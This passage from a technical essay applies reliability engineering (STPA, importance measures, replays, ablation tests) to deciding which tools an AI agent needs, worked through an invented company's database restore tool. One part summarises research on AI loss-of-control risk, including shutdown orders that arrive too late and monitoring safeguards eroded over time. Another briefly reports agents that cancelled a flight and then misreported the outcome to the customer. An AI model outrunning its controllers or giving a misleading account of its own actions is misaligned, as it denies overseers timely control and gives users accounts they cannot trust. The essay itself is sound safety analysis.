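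A fault tree covers only the failures that could lead to its top event, as Ericson points out. If the invented company draws a tree only for outages, it will miss the need to stop a process that is sending customer records to the wrong people while the service runs normally. It would need a separate tree for each outcome it wants to avoid.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is also meant to identify accidents that can happen without any part failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Engineers expected its landing legs to produce false signals when they unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

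Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then go through each control action to see when it could be unsafe, and finally work out how that could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody takes it when it is needed.
- Someone takes it when it does harm.
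- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

To find the situations that call for a capability, the analyst takes an action, such as "restore a backup", and looks for every situation in which not taking it would lead to a loss. The analyst also looks for situations in which taking the action would cause a loss, which shows part of the risk of having the tool. For example, restoring an old backup over good data would destroy recent orders.

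Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They listed what the people involved value, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the other attendees, and turned each value into a possible loss. From these losses they derived rules for using tools. Some block a call, such as an email that would reveal a private appointment. Others require a call, such as an email to each attendee after every change to an event. The rule requiring emails shows that this agent needs an email tool and when it must use it. Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a mathematical model, but not on a running agent.

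Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They found that an order from safety staff to kill a running copy of the agent could come too late, even if everyone recognized the danger, because approval takes time or a warning is waiting in a queue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing may be especially difficult because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. A person who could in principle stop a process may therefore be no substitute for an automatic stop.

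Carlucci and colleagues also found a capability that nobody seemed to have. The public documents named someone who could widen an agent's deployment, but nobody who could narrow it. No usage log would reveal this gap, because a log contains only actions that someone was able to take. They also used a related method, which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work adds up, to describe how a company might gradually weaken its safeguards. One step was removing monitoring rules that had never caught a real problem, which amounts to judging safeguards by how often they are used. They had no internal data to check whether any company does this.

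Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that fault trees and FMEA-style analysis found, and many more. They are the method's leading advocates, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Carlucci and colleagues say that different people using STPA on the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They preferred STPA to fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger. A corrupted database has a clear trigger, so fault trees and FMEA-style analysis suit the restore tool better than they suited that study.

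A team could have a language model draft the list. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest scenarios, but warned that it could skew which ones people consider and did not guarantee full coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and identified hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved.

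### Occasions for the restore tool

Suppose the invented company uses the STPA checks on its restore tool, and records for each event who could respond and how quickly. Its list might begin like this:

| Event | Function needed | Who else could perform it | Time available | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update corrupts the database | Restore the last sound backup | An engineer, in working hours | 1 hour | $50,000 |
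| A clerk deletes some old invoices | Restore those invoices | An engineer, the next day | 1 week | Minor delay |
| A server breaks but the data are intact | Start the service on another server | The agent, with its restart tool | 1 hour | $50,000 |
| The agent restores an old backup over good data | Stop the restore | An engineer who happens to be watching | A few minutes | Loss of recent orders |

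Only the first event is a strong reason to give the agent the restore tool. The deleted invoices can wait for an engineer. The broken server costs as much as the corrupted database, but the agent needs a different tool to deal with it. The last event can happen only because the agent has the restore tool, so the company also needs a quick way to stop a restore.

Each row should also record whether the capability would still work during the event. Leveson and Thomas describe two aircraft battery failures from 2013. Valves and fans should have carried the smoke away, but the battery fault had shut down the unit that powered them. The restore tool would have the same weakness if its credential were stored in the database it was meant to restore.

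### How often will the occasion arise?

The company also needs to estimate how often an update will corrupt the database, even though this may never have happened there. It can draw on similar systems, near misses and the judgement of people who know the service.

Records from similar systems are the best place to start, provided they show how long each system was in operation. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures usually omit this, so readers can count the failures but can't calculate a rate. Six failures could come from a hundred hours of work or from a million. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or tool calls. For a database outage, the natural measure is years of service.

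Suppose three comparable services at the company each ran for a year and needed six restores in total. The estimated rate is two restores per service per year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.4 if the outages were independent. The interval accounts only for chance, and the real uncertainty is larger because the other services may have better or worse updates.

The company can then combine these records with its own. If similar systems had *k* occasions in *S* years, and its own system has had *n* in *T* years, a simple estimate is

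rate = (*k* + *n*) / (*S* + *T*).

After a first quarter without an outage, the estimate falls from 2 to 6/3.25, or about 1.8 a year, so one quiet quarter should hardly change the company's estimate. After a full year without an outage, it is 1.5. If the company thinks the other services are only partly comparable, it can give them less weight. For example, if it counts them as three outages in a year and a half, the estimate after a quiet year is 1.2.

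Near misses help when the full event is rare but its early stages are common. The company might see 24 failed database checks a year and judge that routine repairs won't fix one in twelve, which will then need a restore. This again gives two restores a year. Failed checks are easy to count, but the fraction that would become serious is often a guess. If that fraction could be anywhere from one in forty to one in five, the rate could be from 0.6 to 4.8 restores a year.

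If there are no useful records, the company can ask its engineers for estimates. Each engineer should first give a low, a middle and a high estimate privately, with reasons. They should then discuss their differences and revise their answers. It helps to include some questions whose answers the company already knows, such as how many failed updates a sister service had last year. The company should then give less weight to estimates from engineers whose ranges often miss the known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a formal method for setting these weights.

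Confident estimates can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of the aircraft batteries calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Carlucci and colleagues declined to assign likelihoods to their hazards because, without data on how often the hazards occur, the numbers would have looked better founded than they were. The invented company has more evidence for its estimate, since databases have been failing for decades. It would still be wise to treat its estimate of two outages a year as a range from one every two years to five a year.

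### Measuring importance

To judge how much the restore tool matters, the company also needs to estimate how often recovery fails with and without it. Nobody has tested this yet, so its figures are provisional. Suppose its engineers expect recovery to fail 10% of the time with the tool, rather than the 5% assumed earlier. Without the tool, recovery depends on an engineer. The engineers work 40 of the week's 168 hours, so about 24% of outages will start when one is on duty, and they think they would meet the one-hour limit in five of six such cases. Recovery would then succeed about 20% of the time and fail about 80%.

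At two outages a year, the company would expect 0.2 missed recoveries a year with the tool and 1.6 without it. Reliability engineers use such figures to measure a component's importance in several ways. Let *F* be the present risk, here the expected number of missed recoveries a year. Let *F*(down) be the risk if the component is certain not to work, and *F*(up) the risk if it is certain to work.

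The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced one of the first measures in 1969. Birnbaum importance is the difference that the component makes:

*B* = *F*(down) − *F*(up).

If "up" simply means that the agent has the tool, this is the same as the removal effect. It comes to 1.6 − 0.2, or 1.4 missed recoveries a year. For each outage, it is 0.8 − 0.1, or 70 percentage points.

Risk achievement worth is a ratio instead of a difference:

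RAW = *F*(down) / *F*.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined risk achievement worth as a way to find the safety features that matter most in keeping risk at its present level. The restore tool has a risk achievement worth of 1.6/0.2, or 8, so removing it would multiply missed recoveries by eight. The outage rate cancels out of this ratio, so it would still be 8 with five outages a year or one every two years.

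Fussell-Vesely importance, named after two engineers who worked on it in the 1970s, is the share of the present risk that involves a failure of the component:

FV = *F*(from cut sets that include the component's failure) / *F*.

It requires one more estimate, because a tool that the agent holds may still break. Suppose a quarter of the 0.2 missed recoveries would happen because the restore tool's credential had expired. The tool's Fussell-Vesely importance is then 0.25. (Engineers don't always use these names in the same way. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that definitions vary, so it is best to state the formula.)

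Fixing the credential would reduce missed recoveries to about 0.15 a year, bring the Fussell-Vesely importance close to zero, and raise the risk achievement worth to more than 10. The more reliable the tool is, the less it contributes to present failures and the more the company loses by removing it. Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) makes a similar distinction between parts whose failure contributes to risk and parts that help prevent unwanted states. Fussell-Vesely importance can show which tools to repair, but risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding which to remove.

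Nuclear operators have used these measures to decide which equipment should get special treatment. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an example of the cut-offs. Equipment counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth above 100. The restore tool would qualify while its credential was unreliable but not after the repair, because its Fussell-Vesely importance would then be too low and its risk achievement worth would still be far below 100. A company should therefore not use these cut-offs to decide what to remove.

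The committee considered such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and preferred to calculate a decision's effect on the overall risk wherever possible. Removing the restore tool adds 1.4 missed recoveries a year at $50,000 each, an expected loss of $70,000 a year. Unlike the ratio, this figure depends on how often outages happen. It would be $17,500 at one outage every two years and $175,000 at five a year.

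### Which harm counts?

So far the calculation has counted only missed recoveries. The invented agent also fails at about 4,000 of its 40,000 tasks each year, and most of those failures are minor. If the company counts every failed task equally, removing the restore tool raises the total from 4,000 to 4,001.4. The risk achievement worth falls from 8 to about 1.0004, so the tool looks almost worthless.

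The company changed which harm it counts, and this changed how important the tool appears, although the tool and the outages stayed the same. Boston and colleagues describe the same effect in the monitoring of agents, where an agent that averages 87% accuracy may still fail unpredictably on the complex tasks that carry the most risk.

Weighing each failure by its cost avoids both extremes. If an ordinary failed task costs $5, the 4,000 failures cost about $20,000 a year, and the 0.2 missed recoveries add $10,000. Without the tool, the missed recoveries would cost $80,000, raising the total from $30,000 to $100,000, so the risk achievement worth is about 3.3. This figure depends on the assumed costs of $5 for an ordinary failure and $50,000 for a missed recovery. People may disagree about both, particularly when the harm is to someone outside the company, but they can at least see which assumptions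 they disagree about.

The result also depends on which events are on the list. The advisory committee warned that importance measures are distorted if the analysis leaves out events such as fires, or periods when a reactor is shut down. If the invented company overlooks a situation that calls for the restore tool, it will underestimate the tool's importance. The committee also noted that a group of components can be significant even when each one looks unimportant alone. A company that removes several tools at once because each looks unimportant may therefore lose more than it would expect from the figures for each tool.

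### Can imagination justify keeping everything?

The most serious objection to planning for imagined events is that people can always imagine another one. An engineer who wants the agent to keep its permission to delete backups might say that the storage could fill up one night. Someone else might want it to have payroll access in case the finance team is unavailable. If every such story is enough to justify a permission, the principle of least privilege will no longer rule any out.

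The company can require anyone who claims the agent needs a capability to name a specific event that calls for it, say what harm would follow if the agent could not respond, and describe a test that could show they are wrong. Similarly, Microsoft suggests that for each failure on its own list, a team should ask whether it can occur in the team's system, under what conditions, and whether an existing control would detect or prevent it.

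The claim about deleting backups meets this standard. The event is that the storage fills up, and the consequence is that the next backup fails. The company can test the claim by filling the storage in a copy of the system where the agent lacks the permission. If the storage service removes expired backups by itself and the next backup succeeds, the agent doesn't need the permission for that event. The claim about payroll doesn't yet meet the standard, because "the finance team is unavailable" leaves out which payment would be late, who would suffer and why nobody else could make it. Until someone can supply those details, the claim doesn't justify keeping the agent's payroll access.

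This rule limits the occasions people can make up, but it doesn't help them find the ones they fail to imagine. Microsoft found its seven additions by attacking real agents for a year, and the invented company will also have to add to its list after outages, near misses and drills. To keep the list from only growing, it should also remove entries that a test has refuted.

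## Was the capability unneeded, or did the agent fail to use it?

A log with no restores may mean that there was no outage or that the agent missed one. To find out which, the invented company has to compare its agent's log with its record of outages. Every task then falls into one of four cases:

- The agent needed the tool and called it.
- The agent needed the tool but didn't call it.
- The agent called the tool without needing it.
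- The agent neither needed the tool nor called it.

A count of calls also fails to separate useful calls from needless ones.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted all four cases for small language models doing arithmetic. Each model first tried 4,000 problems ten times without a calculator. If it got a problem wrong even once, the researchers counted the calculator as needed for that problem. They then offered the model a calculator and recorded whether it called it. Two of their four models gave these results:

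| Number of problems | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and called | 253 | 419 |
| Not needed but called | 481 | 335 |
| **Total with a call** | **734** | **754** |
| Needed but not called | 581 | 1,204 |
| Not needed and not called | 2,685 | 2,042 |
| **Total without a call** | **3,266** | **3,246** |

The totals are almost the same, so the two models would look alike in a usage review. But Llama failed about twice as often as Qwen to call a calculator it needed.

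The test counted a problem as needing a calculator unless the model solved it ten times in a row without one. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing that, so a calculator would have made little difference on some of the problems counted as needing one. The test also covers only half of the definition of a required capability, because it shows that the model falls short without the tool but not that the tool would bring it up to standard.

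A call also doesn't show that the agent used what the tool returned. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 1,000 tasks to separate models that skip a needed tool from models that call it and ignore the result. These failures can look the same if we measure only the accuracy of final answers. In *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditing agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label some capabilities as surplus because an agent didn't use them in a recorded run, but they warn that this is only a proxy for being unneeded.

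### Frequent calls that the agent didn't need

The most detailed evidence on needless calls comes from When2Tool, a benchmark that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. It has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. In 15 of them a task involves a single problem, and in the other three it involves a chain of three, where each answer feeds into the next. A model may need a tool for one of three reasons:

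- The calculation is too large, such as multiplying numbers in the trillions.
- The model cannot know the fact, such as the date of an event the researchers invented.
- The procedure has too many steps to follow reliably without running it, such as a program that repeats a calculation 20 times.

Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The researchers made each model answer without tools and counted a tool as necessary for any task the model failed. On average, the six models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks without tools, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

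Without instructions about how often to use tools, the models used them too freely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced the number of calls, but it also suppressed calls the models needed. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on easy tasks and by 11.1 on hard ones, even though it prevented fewer calls on the hard tasks.

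The researchers had more success with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the task. The classifier predicts whether the model needs a tool, and the software then begins the model's reply with a sentence stating that prediction. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also found that leading models made needless calls, using a tool about 20% of the time when none of the available tools was relevant.

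These results show that an agent can use a tool often without needing it often. They are much weaker evidence about a tool that an agent rarely uses. About a third of When2Tool's tasks are hard, so tools are often needed, whereas the invented company's agent rarely needs its restore tool. If a similar classifier suppressed every restore, the average accuracy would hardly change. When2Tool's tools also supply answers that a model can sometimes work out for itself, but no model can restore a database by reasoning alone. The difficulty with the restore tool is recognizing when a restore is needed, which When2Tool doesn't test.

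### Learning from a past failure

Old failures can show whether an agent missed a call it should have made. While hazard analysis looks ahead to events that may never have happened, this method starts from events that did:

1. Find runs that ended badly, using outage records and complaints as well as the agent's own log.
2. Locate the decisive step, where a different action would have changed the outcome.
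3. Ask whether the capability could have made that difference.
4. Restore the situation just before that step, insert the missing call and let the agent continue.

For step 2, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the paper uses the earliest, which may come well before anyone notices the problem. The invented company might notice at 3:00 that its service has been down for an hour, although the agent went wrong at 2:10 by restarting a server when the data were corrupt.

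It is harder to identify when an agent should have made a missed call than to locate a wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of a simulated customer-service agent. They could find an action that put success out of reach in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. Similarly, if a restore takes 20 minutes and the limit is an hour, the agent can make the call at any time in the first 40 minutes of the outage. The company should therefore insert the call at the earliest point when the agent had enough information to see that the data were corrupt. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which replaces single decisions in failed runs, likewise bases each replacement only on what the agent knew at the time.

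Step 4 needs a control, because the agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026) include one in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark set in the simulated back office of an online shop. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace one action and run the agent from there five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which they call a placebo, and subtract its success rate. When they restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the control they would have attributed many such recoveries to the replacement action.

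Their benchmark also contains an example of a needed tool that an agent didn't use. In 33 of the 62 failures, some of the information was in images, and in 17 of those 33, the agent never opened an attachment. These 17 failures were easier to repair, with an average gain of 50.2 points compared with 27.6 when the agent had looked. Making the agent open the image was often enough. The logs of those 17 runs would show no calls to the image viewer, so a reviewer who relied on them might remove the tool the agent should have used.

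Suppose the invented company replays an outage ten times with the restore call inserted, and the service returns within the hour eight times. In ten replays with the agent's original action, it returns in time once. The inserted call therefore raises the rate of recovery within the hour by 70 percentage points on that outage. This measures how much the tool can help if the agent calls it at the right moment, which may be much more than it helps now.

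For example, suppose recovery succeeds 95% of the time when the agent calls the tool and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the agent calls it in 30% of outages, its overall success rate is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20%, or 42.5%. The removal effect is then 22.5 points, although it would be 75 if the agent always called the tool. If the agent never calls it, comparing whole runs with and without the tool will show no effect. A useless tool would give the same result, so the company needs to insert the call to find out which explanation is right.

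A replay's reliability depends on how accurately the original situation is restored. Canale and Soulis built an environment with no randomness, and they check that every earlier observation matches exactly before they change anything. A real company's database will have changed since the outage, so a replay needs a snapshot or careful reconstruction of it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should also measure how faithfully they have restored the state. It lists several methods that already replay changed runs and says that none reports such a measurement.

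Restarting the whole task wouldn't require a snapshot, but the agent might behave differently from the beginning for reasons unrelated to the capability. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the earlier steps fixed to avoid this, and because full reruns are expensive.

### Can a model find the decisive step?

Reading failed runs by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from systems of several cooperating agents, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The researchers then tried using language models for the same task. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

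Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same collection. The models found the decisive step in 43% to 52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long runs (29 steps on average). The scores on long runs differ by multiples of about 3.6 points, which implies only 28 runs, so the differences between models on those runs may be due to chance. The best model that Zhao and colleagues tested on the short runs scored 45%, compared with 12% for guessing.

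Even these figures are hard to interpret, because on some benchmarks a model can score well by always naming the last step. When an agent has merely given up, there is often no decisive step, so by convention the label goes on the point where it stopped. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of runs, but did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm a decisive step. A model may also score badly because it uses a different definition of "decisive". On one set, a model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% after the researchers explained the convention to it.

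Canale and Soulis test whether the model's correction works, so they don't need labels. On their 62 failures, 13 models gained between 32.3 and 51.3 points over the placebo. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The agent repeated all 62 failures reliably in a simulated shop, so the results may be worse on irregular failures in real systems.

A company shouldn't remove a capability just because a model read the log and attributed the failure to something else. On long runs, the model will probably pick the wrong step. It is more useful for suggesting two or three steps that the company can then test by replay. When a failure is rare and expensive, an engineer should read the run as well. With two outages a year, this takes little time, and a missed recovery costs $50,000.

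### Why did the agent miss the call?

If the inserted call would have saved the service, the company still has to find out why the agent didn't make it. It can replay the outage from the same point and change only what the agent sees or which tools it has. This is a suggested procedure, which combines the replay methods above:

| Cause | Change to try in the replay | Remedy if the agent then restores the backup |
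|---|---|---|
| It didn't recognize the occasion | Tell it that the data are corrupt | A clearer alert, training on similar outages, or a fixed rule that starts the restore |
| It couldn't find the tool | Tell it what the restore tool is called and what it does | A better name and description, or a shorter list of tools |
| It chose another tool | Withdraw that tool | Instructions on when to stop trying the other tool |

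An agent that doesn't act on an emergency may still have registered that it needed a tool. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations that could often predict whether a model needed a tool. In most cases where a model's behavior didn't match its need, the activations had correctly indicated whether the tool was needed, but the model didn't act accordingly. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the model "knew". But it suggests that explaining more fully when to use a tool will not always help. A fixed rule in the harness, such as starting a restore whenever a database check fails twice, doesn't depend on the model's decision.

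Asking the model to think first doesn't reliably fix this either. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call tools but didn't produce valid calls.

A second model could watch the agent and step in. Canale and Soulis tested five such supervisors, which could replace one action before the agent did something irreversible. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised success on failing runs by 45.5 points and intervened in only 2 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but only 30.6 when it had to catch them live. A company should therefore test a supervisor on live runs and not assume that a model that diagnoses past failures well will also catch them live.

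If the agent couldn't find the tool, the description is the natural place to start, because the model chooses tools largely from their names and descriptions. The model would have trouble telling when to use a tool described as "Runs recovery job B". A more useful description would be "Replaces a corrupted database with its last sound backup and loses any later orders", because it covers both when to use the tool and when not to.

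An agent that chose another tool may have made a good choice. If it repaired the records by hand within the hour, the outcome was acceptable and it didn't need a restore. If it was still repairing them when the hour ended, the company could instruct it to switch to a restore after two failed repairs, or after 20 minutes.

Whatever the cause, the remedy should target the occasions when the tool is needed. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) points out that stricter prompts tend to change how often a model calls tools in general, without targeting the cases that need correcting. A prompt that encourages more calls could have the same problem. If a new instruction made the invented agent restore the database in every real outage, but also on one ordinary task in 10,000, it would cause about four needless restores a year, twice the number of real outages. Each needless restore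 could destroy recent orders.

A better description, more training or a fixed rule may therefore get the agent to start using a needed tool, and the company should try these before removing it. If the agent still never calls the tool, there is no benefit in the agent having it. The company still needs the restore done, so it should assign the job to an engineer or a separate automatic process.

### Tools that break between uses

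The agent may recognize an outage and correctly call the restore tool, but the tool no longer works. Its credential may have expired, or an update may have changed the format of the backups. Somebody would soon notice if a tool in daily use broke, but a restore tool can stay broken for months, and the fault may only be discovered when a restore fails during an outage.

Engineers have the same problem with alarms and emergency valves, so they test them at regular intervals. If a tool breaks at an average rate of *λ* times a year and someone tests it every *τ* years, the average proportion of time it is broken is approximately

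*λτ* / 2.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), uses this formula for safety equipment. A tool has about a *λτ* chance of breaking between two tests, and if it breaks at a random moment, it stays broken for half the interval on average. The formula assumes that repairs are quick compared with the time between tests.

Suppose the restore tool breaks once every two years, so *λ* is 0.5. With yearly tests it is broken about 25% of the time, and with monthly tests about 2%. Testing every 90 days, as Microsoft advises for emergency accounts, gives about 6%. The approximation is slightly too high for long intervals, because a tool that is already broken can't break again. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average the probability that the equipment has failed by each moment in the interval. For yearly tests, this gives about 21%.

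HSE limits the formula to equipment that people need no more than once a year, but the invented company has two outages a year. Each outage also tests the tool if the agent calls it. If outages arrive at random and the company repairs the tool whenever an outage reveals a fault, the tool will be broken in about 13% of outages with yearly tests and about 2% with monthly ones. A broken tool lowers the chance of recovery from 95% to 20%, which adds an average of $37,500 to the cost of that outage. Testing monthly instead of yearly therefore saves about $8,000 a year, so the eleven extra tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about $730.

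More frequent tests can't reveal a fault that the test doesn't check for. A test that only signs in to the backup system would miss the loss of permission to write to the database. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for such hidden defects to the calculation. If there is a 5% chance that the tool has a hidden defect, monthly tests leave it unusable about 7% of the time instead of 2%, and even daily tests couldn't bring that below 5%. The best test is therefore a full restore into a copy of the service.

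The same notes also include downtime from testing and repairs. If each test took the restore tool out of use for an hour, testing about once every eight days would give the least downtime. Testing more often would add more downtime than it prevented.

Credentials often expire on a fixed date, so the company can put that date in a calendar rather than wait for a test to reveal the problem. Other breakages come from changes, such as a new model or a rewritten harness, so the company should test the tool after each change. Some of these tests should be staged outages in which nobody tells the agent what is wrong, because testing the tool alone can't show whether the agent would call it.

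Breakages can also mislead someone studying an old failure. If the restore tool's credential had expired on the day of the outage, an exact replay with the restore call inserted would fail again, and the tool would look useless. The company should repeat the replay with a working credential before deciding that the agent didn't need the tool.

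## How is a removal test run?

A removal test, which AI researchers call an ablation, runs an agent on the same occasions with and without a capability and compares the outcomes. The replays in the previous section inserted a missing call to measure how much the restore tool could help. A removal test lets the agent decide whether to call the tool, so it measures how much the tool helps in practice, including on occasions when the agent fails to use it.

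The test has six steps:

1. Write down the acceptable outcome and how to analyze the results.
2. Build occasions that call for the capability.
3. Run the agent from the same starting state with the capability and without it.
4. Repeat the runs many times.
5. Score the outcomes without knowing which runs had the capability.
6. Report the removal effect for each kind of occasion.

### Setting up the comparison

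The invented company will accept an outcome if its service is running again within an hour. It also has to decide beforehand how many recent orders the agent may lose, and whether a run counts as a success if the agent calls an engineer who then fixes the database. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) show how to make such a plan credible in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a study of how agents respond to failed tool calls. They fixed their plans before collecting any data, then archived them with digital fingerprints of the files so that readers can check that nothing changed afterwards.

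Engineers can create a situation that calls for the restore tool by copying the service, corrupting the database in the copy and sending the agent the alert it would get in production. They should then confirm that the problem can be solved with the tool, for example by running the correct steps from a script. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, uses a similar check. It replays a planned sequence of tool calls for each task and discards the task if the sequence fails.

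The engineers should also run the agent in the copy with a healthy database. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from faults, compares runs with and without a fault because an agent that can't do the ordinary task will also fail the faulty one, whether or not it can recover from faults. The engineers shouldn't try many outages without the tool and keep only those in which the agent failed, because some of those failures would be due to chance.

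Some occasions should look like an emergency but not require the tool. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should act in one task and hold back in the other, so an agent that always acts gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. A test at the invented company could pair a corrupted database with a broken server whose data are intact, with the same alert for both. Restoring the database would save the service in the first case but destroy recent orders in the second.

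Everything except the capability should be the same in both conditions, including the alert, the model, the time limit and the other tools. The order of the tools can also matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, found that shuffling the tool descriptions changed performance considerably on tasks that didn't benefit from tools. The agent's instructions need checking too, because an agent told to use the restore tool when data are corrupt may waste time looking for it if it has been removed. The prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) tells the agent to stop and report the failed step if no available tool or approach can complete it. Such an instruction should be in both conditions or neither, because it might make an agent hand an outage to an engineer sooner.

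### Randomness and scoring

Woo and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores from single runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran each condition once could mistake such a difference for an effect of removing the capability. *UndoBench* reduces this problem by giving both runs in a pair the same random seed, the number software uses to generate its random choices. Woo and colleagues used software that always produces the same output for the same input, so any difference in the agent's next action had to come from what they changed.

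Many deployed agents, however, make random choices, and a run without randomness shows only one of the things such an agent might do. The invented company should therefore use its production settings, run each condition many times, and alternate between the conditions. If it ran all the tests with the tool in March and all those without it in April, an update to the model in between could look like an effect of the tool.

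A program can do most of the scoring. It can check whether the service responds, how long the recovery took and how many orders are missing, without looking at which tools the agent had. If a person has to judge a run, the company should hide the list of tool calls, because a restore call would reveal which condition the run was in.

The agent's final message needs a separate check. Liu and colleagues combine an automatic check of the agent's actions with a language model's judgement of its reply. This catches agents that hold back only after they have acted. For example, several models canceled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement and told the customer that the rebooking had failed. During an outage, an agent might likewise overwrite the database and then advise against a restore.

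### Four ways to take a capability away

Testers can remove a capability in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| What the testers do | What the agent finds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool and withdraw its permission | No such tool on its list | How would the agent do if it had never had the capability? |
| Leave the tool visible but refuse the call | A message that it lacks permission | What happens if we withdraw the permission and leave the tool? |
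| Return an error | A message that something went wrong | What happens if the tool is broken on the day? |
| Offer a narrower version | A tool with fewer options | How much of the capability does the agent need? |

Hiding the tool is closest to permanent removal, so it measures the removal effect as defined earlier. The testers also have to withdraw the permission, because an agent with a command line might be able to use the capability without the tool.

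An agent learns about a refusal later than it learns about a missing tool. Liu and colleagues distinguish tasks where the agent can see beforehand that it lacks a tool from tasks where it discovers during the work that a tool has failed. An agent whose call will be refused might take the service offline to prepare for a restore and only then learn that it can't do one. If the agent does worse when the tool is refused than when it is hidden, a company that withdraws the permission should also remove the tool from the agent's list.

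Returning an error tests how the agent handles a fault as well as whether it needs the tool. *Hell or High Water* (2025) can replace the first function an agent tries with a version that always fails, so the agent has to solve the problem another way. But agents often respond badly to errors. An agent should correct a wrong argument, stop and tell the user when it is denied permission, and usually try again after a temporary fault. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. The position of the error message in the conversation also affected what the models did next.

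An agent that fails after an error may therefore have misunderstood the problem. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, found that a brief hint about what had gone wrong turned most failures into successes. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes cases where trying again works, cases where the agent must switch to another tool, and cases where nothing will work. The invented company could label its staged outages the same way. If an outage still has a solution but the agent finds it only with a hint, the company learns more about the agent's diagnosis than about its need for the restore tool.

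A narrower version of the tool could restore only the latest backup, and only over the service that is down. If the agent recovers as often with this version as with the full tool, it doesn't need the other options in the outages tested. Those outages have to include some that might require the other options, because a tool limited to the latest backup would work in most outages but fail when that backup was corrupted too.

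### Why the test needs an inert tool

Hiding a tool both removes its function and shortens the text the model reads. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that the text alone can have a large effect.

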